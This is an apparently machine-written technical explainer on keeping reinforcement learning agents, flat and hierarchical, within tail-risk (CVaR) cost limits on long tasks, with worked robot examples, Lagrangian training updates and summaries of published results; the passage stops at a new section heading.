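# How hierarchical reinforcement learning agents keep within tail-risk safety limits on long tasks

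## Cost limits, tail risk and hierarchical agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action, the surroundings change in response, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which rises when the agent does something damaging or dangerous, and sets a limit on it. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent into a level that plans and a level that acts, mostly so that it can manage tasks too long to learn in one piece. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023) point out in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that these two lines of research have mostly developed separately. Agents that have to be safe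 over long tasks need both.

Take a robot that has to cross a building to a charging dock at the far end. It cannot pass through the walls. Some of the floor is slippery: the robot can drive over it, but every step there costs 1. In the vocabulary of the field a wall is an obstacle and a slippery area is a hazard. An obstacle removes a route altogether, whereas a hazard leaves the route open at a price, and most of the interesting decisions are about when to pay. Simulated test tasks usually contain both. *AutoCost* (2023) describes the hazards of Safety Gym, a widely used set of such tasks, as dangerous but non-physical areas, and its pillars as fixed obstacles. (Bumping into a pillar also incurs a cost in the tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). The walls in the robot's building cost nothing to touch.)

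### The constrained problem

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. An episode is one run of the task, here one crossing, which ends when the robot reaches the dock or runs out of time. The reward is −1 for every step before the dock, so the quickest crossing has the highest total reward. The episode cost $C$ is the sum of the costs over all steps, which for this robot is the number of steps it spent on slippery floor. Wheels slip and starting positions vary, so $C$ differs from one crossing to the next even when the policy stays the same.

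A Markov decision process is the standard description of such a task: states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds the cost and a limit $K$. With $R$ for the total reward of an episode, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le K .$$

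Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use episodes of at most 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. Under that limit, the robot could take an average of up to 25 slippery steps per crossing.

The sum in $C$ is undiscounted, so a cost late in the episode counts as much as an early one. Many formulations instead multiply a cost $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. This discounting is mathematically convenient but rather odd as a way to represent safety, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a slippery step 500 steps into the crossing would count for less than a hundredth of one at the start.

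The constraint in a CMDP applies to the average cost. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical plant with a maximum temperature, where such a constraint keeps the expected cost down over many episodes but does not prohibit individual violations. Whether that is enough depends on the application. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) illustrate a cumulative limit with an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Lu and colleagues use a similar example to show the problem with averages. Even if the cars in a fleet use less energy on average than their batteries hold, some may still be stranded on the motorway.

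A limit on every episode is the opposite extreme. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a requirement that the total cost stay below the threshold with probability 1. They also list limits on every step, which would suit the robot poorly. When a step costs either 0 or 1, a per-step limit either permits the slippery floor without restriction or forbids it entirely. A tail limit is stricter than a limit on the average cost but looser than a limit on every episode. It applies to the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth.

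The three limits are nested. The average cost over the worst episodes is at least the average over all episodes and at most the cost of the single worst one. So if a policy keeps every episode within 25, its tail average is also within 25, and if its tail average is within 25, so is its mean, but the converse is false in both cases.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Tetteh and Fleming give an example of the gap between mean and tail costs. Suppose the robot never touches the slippery floor in 90 crossings out of 100, but spends 100 steps there in each of the other 10. The mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one crossing in ten has a cost of 100, four times the limit.

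Two quantities describe the bad end of such a distribution. Both depend on a number $\alpha$, the tail mass, which is the fraction of episodes that counts as the tail: $\alpha = 0.1$ means the worst 10%, and $\alpha = 1$ means all episodes. Value at risk, or VaR, is the lowest cost level that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes exceeds:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf\{k : \Pr(C > k) \le \alpha\}.$$

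Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$. Write $F_C^{-1}(u)$ for the cost at quantile $u$, so that $F_C^{-1}(0.5)$ is the median. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

For the robot, $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is 0 up to $u = 0.9$ and 100 above it. The integral from 0.9 to 1 is 10, and dividing by 0.1 gives a CVaR of 100. The policy's mean cost of 10 meets a mean limit of 25, but its CVaR is four times a tail limit of 25. With a hundred recorded episodes, averaging the ten largest costs replaces the integral.

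A claim that an agent satisfies a CVaR limit means little without the value of $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows beyond 0.1, the tail includes more harmless crossings, and CVaR falls as $10/\alpha$, to 50 at $\alpha = 0.2$, 25 at $\alpha = 0.4$ and the mean of 10 at $\alpha = 1$. The same robot meets a limit of 25 if the tail is the worst 40% of episodes, but far exceeds it if the tail is the worst 10%.

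Papers differ on what $\alpha$ stands for. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses it for the tail mass, as here, and also gives an equivalent minimisation formula that suits training. In Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, $\alpha$ is a confidence level, so their 0.9 corresponds to a tail mass of 0.1. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) lists average value-at-risk, expected shortfall and expected tail loss as other names for conditional value-at-risk.

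Many papers, including Lu and colleagues', introduce CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at least VaR. This shortcut is correct for continuous distributions but can fail when several outcomes have the same cost. The robot's VaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0, because exactly 10% of its crossings cost more than 0. Every crossing costs at least 0, so the shortcut averages all hundred and returns the mean, 10, instead of the correct 100. Averaging only the crossings strictly above VaR gives the right answer here, but at $\alpha = 0.2$ it gives 100 instead of 50. Sarykalin and colleagues explain that the correct definition may have to split a block of equal outcomes and count only part of it. They credit this construction to Rockafellar and Uryasev, whose *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* dealt with discrete losses. The quantile formula does the splitting automatically,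 which matters because episode costs are often whole numbers, many of them zero.

A limit on VaR restricts how often the cost may pass some level, but not how high it goes in those episodes. If the robot's ten bad crossings came to cost 200 each, VaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ would remain 0 and the mean would rise only to 20, still within the limit, while CVaR would double to 200. However, CVaR estimates are noisier, as Sarykalin and colleagues note, because at $\alpha = 0.1$ only ten episodes in a test of 100 count toward the estimate.

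A policy is tail-safe when its CVaR at the stated $\alpha$ is within the cost limit. Tetteh and Fleming use the term with $\alpha = 0.1$ and stress that tail-safe policies can still have episodes over the limit. If nine of the robot's ten worst crossings cost 20 and the tenth costs 70, their average is 25, which meets a limit of 25 even though one crossing is far over it.

### Why long tasks are hard for a flat agent

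A flat agent uses one policy to pick every elementary action from the start to the dock. Lu and colleagues knew of no constrained method designed for long tasks, and wrote that existing methods could typically reach only goals that were not too far away. Some of the reasons for this limit are unrelated to safety.

The reward is sparse. A crossing that runs out of time a metre from the dock scores the same as one in which the robot never left the first room, so the robot has nothing to learn from until it happens to reach the dock. Even then, the signal is faint when the dock is far away. Suppose arrival is worth 1 and the discount is 0.99 per step. A wasted step lowers the value of the robot's position by about 0.009 when the dock is 10 steps away, but by only about 0.00007 when it is 500 steps away. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy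 Learning*, state the general result that, with sparse reward and discounting, the advantage of any single action shrinks exponentially with the distance to the goal.

Learned values are rarely accurate to that many decimals, and they get worse with distance from the end of the task. Most agents learn them by temporal-difference learning, in which the algorithm moves its estimate for each state towards the reward just received plus its estimate for the next state. An error in one state's estimate therefore spreads to the states before it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, isolated this effect with a combination lock, a toy problem with 256 to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the beginning. They compared one-step learning with a version that looks 64 steps ahead before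 it relies on an estimate, and so passes errors along 64 times less often. Both fitted their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the true ones, and the gap grew with distance from the end. Its performance also fell faster as the lock got longer. Bigger networks and other settings helped little.

Mistakes in acting also accumulate. If the robot makes a ruinous error on one step in a thousand, it will complete 99% of ten-step crossings but only 37% of thousand-step ones.

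A cost limit can also discourage the robot from exploring. Training commonly enforces the limit by subtracting a penalty for cost from the reward. Early on, the robot has never reached the dock but has often been on slippery floor, so it has learned only that moving around incurs cost, and it can satisfy the limit by staying in the first room. Tetteh and Fleming observe that risk-sensitive penalties can make exploration conservative. They judge tail safety together with total reward because a policy can always lower its cost by abandoning the task.

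### Hierarchical agents

A hierarchical agent splits a long task between two levels. The upper level decides where to go next or which skill to use, and the lower level picks the elementary actions to do it. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes the benefit as a shorter effective horizon, since a handful of upper-level decisions may cover hundreds of elementary steps. The agent then traces rewards and errors back through far fewer decisions.

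The lower level is often a goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, which takes a goal $g$ as well as the state. One trained network can then guide the agent to any doorway in the building when given that doorway as $g$. A flat agent can also be goal-conditioned, with the dock as its goal. The hierarchical version uses two policies. The upper one takes the state and the final goal and outputs a nearby subgoal $w$, and the lower one, $\pi(a \mid s, w)$, only has to reach $w$.

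Hierarchical agents differ mainly in their top level. In Lu and colleagues' agent, the top level is a search procedure. The lower level first learns to move between nearby points and to estimate the reward and cost of each move. The search then combines these moves into a list of waypoints that leads to the goal. For example, the route to a dock might go through a doorway, a corner and another doorway.

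In other designs, the upper level also learns. It proposes subgoals and uses reinforcement learning to improve its proposals based on how the episode turns out, while the lower level learns to reach them. Designers don't have to supply a search procedure, but they have to train two policies, and each policy's results depend on the other.

The upper level can also choose among skills, called options. Klissarov and colleagues define an option as having its own policy, a rule for the states in which it may start, and a rule for when it stops. An example is "follow this corridor to its end". An option need not last a fixed number of steps or aim at a particular point, although one that does aim at a point is just a subgoal written in different notation.

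Hierarchy helps, but only partly. Park and colleagues trained agents on up to a billion recorded steps of four very hard simulated robot tasks. None of the four standard flat methods they first tried solved all four tasks, and agents without a hierarchical policy struggled to succeed at all on a task that involves moving many cubes into place. No hierarchical method mastered all four tasks either, and Park and colleagues conclude that two levels only mitigate the accumulation of errors. One remaining problem, according to *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that an upper level that ranks subgoals by their learned value still relies on noisy estimates about a distant goal.

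A good upper level cannot make up for a badly trained lower level. Zhou and colleagues gave goal-conditioned policies a perfect planner that always supplied the right nearby subgoal. Policies trained by imitation on distant goals still did badly, and those trained by reinforcement learning showed a milder decline. This happens because a distant goal carries little information about the next action. For example, three objects can be put in place in six orders, so the finished arrangement gives little indication of which to pick up first. A policy trained mostly on such goals learns to rely less on the goal, even when the goal is close.

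A hierarchical agent's set of skills may rule out the best behaviour entirely. Klissarov and colleagues describe a ready-made skill for opening doors, which saves the agent from learning the motor control but fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. A poor division of the task can also make learning slower than with a flat agent.

The cost limit covers the whole crossing, but each hop or skill along the way uses up some of it. When several levels and many subtasks share the limit, which part of the agent tracks how much has been used, and can that tracking cover the worst crossings as well as the average one?

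## Training a policy under a CVaR limit

A flat agent uses one policy for every step, so the whole limit applies to that policy. Training this policy under a CVaR limit uses the standard method for a limit on the average, with one extra variable.

### A price on cost

Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy, usually the weights of a neural network. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes $\theta$ to improve a single quantity, but a constrained problem has two, reward and cost. The Lagrangian combines them:

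$$L(\theta,\lambda) = -\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]-K), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower $L$ and adjusts $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, to raise it. If a policy's mean cost is above $K$, $L$ grows without bound as $\lambda$ increases. If the mean cost is at most $K$, $L$ is highest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals $-\mathbb{E}[R]$. So the policy with the lowest maximum $L$ over $\lambda$ is the one with the highest expected reward among those that meet the limit.

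In practice the agent runs a batch of episodes, adjusts the policy, and then updates the multiplier with the batch's average cost $\bar C$ and a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar C - K)\bigr).$$

With $K = 25$ and $\eta = 0.01$, a batch with an average cost of 40 raises $\lambda$ by 0.15, and a batch with an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.10. Each unit of cost counts as a loss of $\lambda$ units of reward. The robot loses 1 reward per step on its way to the charging dock, so at $\lambda = 2$ avoiding a slippery step is worthwhile if the detour adds fewer than two steps. While the average cost stays above the limit, $\lambda$ keeps rising and longer detours become worthwhile.

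Several well-known algorithms work this way, including PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that restricts how far each update can move the policy. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that these methods constrain only the expected total cost and leave the tail uncontrolled. The robot with one terrible crossing in ten has a mean cost well within the limit, so the multiplier update above would lower the multiplier to zero and remove the penalty.

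### Writing the tail as an average

The obvious repair is to put $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)$ where $\mathbb{E}[C]$ stood. The trouble is that the quantile formula for CVaR depends on which episodes are the worst, and that changes whenever the policy does. Training algorithms work most easily with a plain average of some number computed from each episode. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that supplies one:

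$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\bigr]\right\}.$$

Here $\nu$ is a trial threshold. The expression in braces is $\nu$ plus $1/\alpha$ times the average excess cost above $\nu$. If ten equally likely episodes have costs of 0 for six of them and 5, 10, 20 and 60 for the rest, the tail at $\alpha = 0.2$ is the two worst episodes, so CVaR is their average, 40.

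| $\nu$ | Average excess over $\nu$ | Expression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 47.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 42.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 40 |
| 15 | 5 | 40 |
| 20 | 4 | 40 |
| 30 | 3 | 45 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 |

Raising $\nu$ by 1 adds 1 to the first term and lowers the second by the fraction of episodes above $\nu$, divided by $\alpha$. The decrease is larger than the increase while more than 20% of episodes lie above $\nu$, and smaller once fewer than 20% do. The two are equal when exactly 20% lie above, which here is true of any $\nu$ from 10 up to 20. The lowest of these values, 10, is the VaR.

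For a fixed $\nu$, the expression is a plain average over episodes, so it can be estimated from a batch of episodes without ranking them. Every $\nu$ gives a value at least as high as CVaR, so if the expression is within $K$ for any $\nu$, CVaR is too. With a limit of 45, for example, the policy above is safe because its CVaR is 40, but at $\nu = 0$ the expression gives 47.5. Sampling error aside, a badly chosen $\nu$ can make a safe policy look unsafe, but it can't make an unsafe policy look safe. Training can therefore search for $\nu$ and the policy at the same time. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) proves that this joint problem is equivalent to the original one.

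### Three updates at three speeds

The Lagrangian now has three arguments:

$$L(\theta,\nu,\lambda) = -\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\left(\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\bigr] - K\right).$$

The algorithm of Chow and colleagues descends in $\theta$ and $\nu$ and ascends in $\lambda$. (They minimise a discounted cost where this version maximises reward, which changes some signs but not the method.) In each round the agent runs $N$ episodes with the current policy. Write $R_i$ and $C_i$ for the reward and cost of episode $i$, and $n$ for the number of episodes that cost at least $\nu$. The updates are

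$$\nu \leftarrow \nu - \zeta_\nu\,\lambda\left(1 - \frac{n}{\alpha N}\right),$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \zeta_\theta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\left(-R_i + \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\max(0,\,C_i-\nu)\right),$$

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \zeta_\lambda\left(\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\,C_i-\nu) - K\right).$$

The vector $g_i$ is the sum of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the steps of episode $i$, and moving $\theta$ in its direction makes the episode more likely. The second update therefore makes episodes with high reward more likely and episodes with a large excess cost less likely. The update needs no model of the environment, because $\theta$ affects only how the agent chooses actions, not how the environment responds to them.

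The first update moves $\nu$ towards the VaR. With the ten costs above and $\nu = 5$, four episodes cost at least $\nu$, but only two belong in the tail, so $\nu$ rises. At $\nu = 30$, only one episode costs that much, so $\nu$ falls. The third update is the old multiplier rule with an estimate of CVaR in place of the average cost. The algorithm also caps $\lambda$, and doubles the cap if $\lambda$ settles at it.

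The step sizes $\zeta$ shrink at different rates during training. In round $k$ they might be $k^{-0.6}$ for $\nu$, $k^{-0.8}$ for the policy parameters $\theta$ and $k^{-1}$ for the multiplier $\lambda$. Eventually $\nu$ moves much faster than the policy, and the policy much faster than the multiplier. This gives $\nu$ time to catch up with the policy's VaR before the policy changes noticeably, and gives the policy time to adapt to the multiplier before the multiplier does. The convergence proof depends on this separation because it treats the slower variables as constants when analysing a faster one.

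Chow and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the policy converges to a locally optimal one. The three variables end at a local saddle point $(\theta^*,\nu^*,\lambda^*)$, which means that

$$L(\theta,\nu,\lambda^*) \ \ge\ L(\theta^*,\nu^*,\lambda^*) \ \ge\ L(\theta^*,\nu^*,\lambda)$$

for all $\theta$ and $\nu$ close to $\theta^*$ and $\nu^*$ and all $\lambda \ge 0$. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a bounded episode length, a smooth policy, and at least one policy strictly inside the limit. A much better policy may exist further away. The theorem is also about where training ends up. On the way there, as Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, note, Lagrangian methods put no bound on how badly the agent breaks the limit.

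Chow and colleagues tried the algorithm on two small problems. In one, a buyer has up to 20 steps to buy at a price that, at each step, doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves. The limit required the CVaR, here the average total cost of the worst 5% of episodes, to be at most 3. Without the limit, the learned policy had a mean cost of 1.18 and a CVaR of 4.46. With it, the mean and CVaR were both 2.00. This policy met the limit but left a third of it unused and raised the mean cost by 70%. Chow and colleagues attribute this to a local optimum and suggest mixing in some of the unconstrained policy to use the rest of the limit. A variant that learns from each step and includes the running cost in the state did better, with a mean of 1.34 and a CVaR of 2.21.

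The other problem was choosing advertisements for a website visitor over 15 steps. The limit required an average of at least 0.12 clicks in the worst 5% of cases. The constrained policy averaged 0.13 clicks in those cases, compared with 0.04 without the limit, but the average over all cases fell from 0.40 to 0.29. Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues later used the same Lagrangian to train options in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (2019).

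Although these tasks are short, Chow and colleagues used 500,000 sampled episodes for the first and a million for the second.

### Why small tails are noisy

CVaR training needs many episodes because an episode contributes to the penalty in the update for $\theta$ only if its cost is above $\nu$. With the ten costs above and $\nu = 15$, only two episodes contribute, with weights of $25\lambda$ and $225\lambda$. The other eight affect the update only through their rewards. Under a mean limit, every episode with a nonzero cost would contribute to the penalty, with weights from $5\lambda$ to $60\lambda$.

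A smaller $\alpha$ leaves fewer episodes in the tail and gives each a larger weight, $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a batch of 100 episodes contains one tail episode on average, and more than a third of batches contain none.

Tangri and Calliess measure the error in CVaR estimates by their relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. Under some regularity assumptions, they prove that the relative variance of estimates of a CVaR constraint and its gradient grows in proportion to $1/(\alpha N)$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of worst outcomes considered and $N$ is the number of episodes. Estimating CVaR over the worst 1% of outcomes instead of the worst 10% therefore takes ten times as many episodes for the same relative accuracy.

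They also measured what this does to training. The aim was for at most 2% of episodes to exceed the cost limit. A policy meets this aim if its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.02$ is within the limit. The three simulated tasks were a four-legged robot with a battery budget, a robot that navigates around hazards, and a small grid with icy tiles. Two of the methods limit CVaR. One adds a Lagrangian to PPO, and the other, CVaR-CPO, restricts the size of each policy update and learns an estimate of the whole cost distribution. Tangri and Calliess's own method, Canary, bounds the chance of exceeding the limit using only the mean and variance of the cost, so every episode with a nonzero cost contributes. The table gives the share of 30 training runs that kept within 2% on average over the second half of training, with the average reward in brackets.

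| Method | Battery | Navigation | Icy grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a limit | 0% (1,321) | 0% (69.0) | 0% (1.00) |
| PPO with a CVaR limit | 3% (48) | 47% (7.3) | 0% (1.00) |
| CVaR-CPO | 0% (123) | 87% (6.4) | 53% (0.93) |
| Canary | 100% (81) | 87% (4.0) | 87% (0.67) |

Any run that went over 2% must have broken its CVaR limit for at least part of that time, so the two CVaR methods often failed to enforce their own limit. These failures are perhaps unsurprising at 2%. On the icy grid, the Lagrangian version exceeded the limit in 35% of episodes, no better than the 31% for PPO without any limit. Canary was at least as reliable on every task, but earned less reward than CVaR-CPO on all three. The table records how often episodes exceeded the limit but not by how much, so it doesn't show whether Canary's policies were tail-safe. Canary also loses its advantage when nearly all episodes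 have zero cost, because the mean and variance then depend on as few episodes as the tail does.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) offers another way to use more of the data, for the related problem of optimising CVaR directly. CVaR is an average of quantiles, so the method adds an objective for the quantiles, which can use data from all episodes.

### Tails over episodes and tails over steps

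A different approach gets many samples from each episode by changing what the tail consists of. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, pool the individual steps of all episodes, with less weight on later steps, and apply the risk measure to that pool. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that share the form of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with other functions allowed in place of $\frac{1}{\alpha}\max(0,\cdot)$. CVaR is one member. For a step with cost $c(s,a)$ and a threshold $t$, the CVaR version charges

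$$t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\max\bigl(0,\ c(s,a)-t\bigr).$$

Since this is a charge on a single step, an ordinary algorithm such as PPO can treat it as part of the reward.

Policies can rank in opposite orders depending on whether the tail is taken over steps or over episodes. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, there is no discounting, and each of three policies makes ten crossings of ten steps. The tail over steps is then the worst ten of a policy's hundred steps, and the tail over episodes is the worst of its ten crossings.

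| Policy | CVaR over steps | CVaR over episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A: one step of cost 1 in every crossing | 1 | 1 |
| B: ten steps of cost 1 in one crossing, none in the others | 1 | 10 |
| C: one step of cost 3 in every crossing | 3 | 3 |

With a limit of 5 on the episode tail, A and C pass and B fails. With a limit of 2 on the step tail, A and B pass and C fails.

When each step costs either 0 or 1, a tail limit in the step version is equivalent to a mean limit. If a fraction $p$ of the pooled steps is slippery, the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ is 1 when $p \ge \alpha$ and $p/\alpha$ otherwise, so it depends only on $p$, the average cost per step. A limit of 0.5 at $\alpha = 0.1$ allows at most 5% of steps to be slippery on average, regardless of how those steps are distributed among crossings. The step version therefore doesn't protect the charging robot against a rare crossing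 with many slippery steps. It makes more sense for a cost like speed, where a single very fast step is dangerous.

The step version has a stronger theory. With $t$ fixed, the problem is an ordinary CMDP with altered rewards, so the best value of the Lagrangian problem equals that of the constrained one. Lee and colleagues extend this to the full problem, provided that some policy is strictly within the limits for every $t$ in a region around the best $t$. They object that Chow and colleagues show no meaningful relation between the constrained problem and its Lagrangian. That seems too harsh, since a local saddle point does solve the constrained problem among nearby policies, but Chow and colleagues have no result for the problem as a whole. The stronger guarantee takes a lot of computation, because each update of $t$ and $\lambda$ requires training a policy almost to completion.

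Lee and colleagues tested the method on four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, using the simplest robot and adding some noise to its actions. The average cost over the last ten evaluation episodes was 0 on all four tasks, compared with 38 to 207 for PPO without a limit. Reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 on pressing buttons and from 21.9 to 13.6 on reaching goals, but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 on pushing a box. Step costs in these tasks are 0 or 1, so the constraint was in effect a strict limit on the mean. Ten episodes are also too few to estimate a tail reliably. In separate tests with speed limits, the threshold $t$ correctly settled at the matching quantile of the robots' speeds.

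### A CVaR limit on a walking robot

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) applied the whole-episode method to a real four-legged robot. They required the average return of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes to stay above a threshold, which limits the tail of the reward rather than of a separate cost. They wanted the robot to handle conditions that were absent from its training.

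In theory, a CVaR limit should help when the transition probabilities differ from those in training. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves that the CVaR of a total cost equals the highest expected cost an adversary could cause by changing the transition probabilities, if the changes can multiply the probability of any whole episode by at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the adversary could make the worst episodes up to 20 times as likely.

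Zeng and Dixit found the original policy update fragile in practice and replaced it with a version of PPO. They clip the penalty, as PPO does its usual loss, so that a few terrible episodes can't produce an enormous update when $\alpha$ is small. They also cut episodes short and fill in the rest with a learned estimate of the future return, since waiting for complete episodes wastes time when thousands of simulated robots run in parallel. At each update, the threshold becomes 70% of its old value plus 30% of the current VaR of the return. Since the VaR of a return is never below its CVaR, this keeps pushing up the returns of the worst episodes. Because the threshold moves, the experiment tested a way of making a robot sturdier, not whether training can meet a fixed limit.

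Training used 2,048 simulated robots on flat ground and took about 15 minutes. At $\alpha = 0.25$ the method learned more slowly than plain PPO at first but ended with a similar return. The simpler PPO with a CVaR limit, which also did badly in Tangri and Calliess's tests, was unstable and slower to converge.

Zeng and Dixit then tested policies trained at five values of $\alpha$, along with plain PPO, in eight altered simulations. Smaller values of $\alpha$ did better in four of them: rough ground, random pushes, delayed commands and drifting velocity readings. In the last two, the policy trained at $\alpha = 0.05$ had nearly twice the mean and tail return of plain PPO. The policy trained at $\alpha = 0.25$ was best with altered friction and with stale observations, and plain PPO was best on a slope and with altered joint gains. The adversary theorem explains only part of this pattern. Its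 adversary multiplies the probabilities of events in training, so it can't add events that never occur there. Neither rough ground nor slopes occurred in training, yet the tail limit helped on rough ground and not on slopes.

On the real robot, they ran 15 trials for each policy and setting. In the "grass" setting, soft cones lay hidden under artificial turf.

| | $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\alpha = 0.25$ | Plain PPO |
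|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground: success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat ground: reward per second | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Ramp: success | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Ramp: reward per second | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| Grass: success | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| Grass: reward per second | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

There were so few trials that the gap between 60% and 55% on grass is less than one trial. The larger differences suggest that the best $\alpha$ depends on the ground. The most cautious policy was best at staying upright on grass, but its steps were so short that it failed to climb the ramp about 30% of the time.

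Cutting episodes short would hide tail risk if the same method had to enforce a cost limit. The learned estimate that replaces the rest of the episode is an average, so variation after the cut disappears from the data. Suppose the cut comes before the robot reaches the slippery floor, and the ten costs in the earlier example are all incurred after it. Every shortened episode then gets the same estimate, 9.5, so CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ comes out as 9.5 instead of 40. To avoid this, the agent would need a distributional cost critic, which predicts the whole distribution of the remaining cost.

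## Estimating the tail of future cost

Many reinforcement learning agents train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. When the safety limit is on mean cost, a cost critic learns a single number for each state and action, the average future cost $Q(s,a)$. Temporal-difference learning moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $c + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $c$ is the cost of the step and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action.

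A distributional critic applies the same rule to the whole distribution of the future cost $Z(s,a)$:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} c + \gamma Z(s',a'),$$

where the sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. Suppose the robot stands at a doorway. The slippery route ahead costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, while a detour always costs 12. The slippery route has the lower mean cost, but its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 100. A critic that knows both distributions can steer the policy towards the detour at the doorway itself, even if the current batch happens to contain no bad crossing. It can also learn from stored steps of old episodes, which saves data.

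A network can only output numbers, so each design has to choose which numbers stand for the distribution.

### A mean and a variance

The simplest choice is two numbers. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, added a cost critic of this kind to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience and rewards some randomness in the policy to keep it exploring. One network learns the mean $Q$ and another the variance $V$. The rule for the variance comes from squaring the equation for $Z$:

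$$V(s,a) = c^2 + 2\gamma c\,\mathbb{E}[Q'] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[V' + Q'^2] - Q(s,a)^2,$$

where $Q'$ and $V'$ are the values at the next state and action. WCSAC then treats the future cost as Gaussian. With $\mu$ for the mean, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and distribution function of the standard normal,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}.$$

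For the slippery route, $\mu = 10$ and $\sigma = 30$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the fraction is about 1.75, so the formula gives about 63, but the true value is 100.

The Gaussian approach came from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), which used it for speed. Training needs a CVaR for every stored step in every update, and a formula gives it immediately. The paper accepts the thin Gaussian tail because, it argues, a collision sets a minimum reward and so losses are bounded. The slippery route's cost is also bounded, but the formula still misses more than a third of it.

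The Gaussian formula can also overestimate CVaR. Yang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of mean limits with an agent that can move twice, each time for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, under a limit of 1.95. If it moves with probability 0.9 each time, its mean cost of 1.8 is within the limit, but 81% of episodes cost 2. For this agent, the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 2.5 at $\alpha = 0.1$, although no episode can cost more than 2.

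### Bins and quantiles

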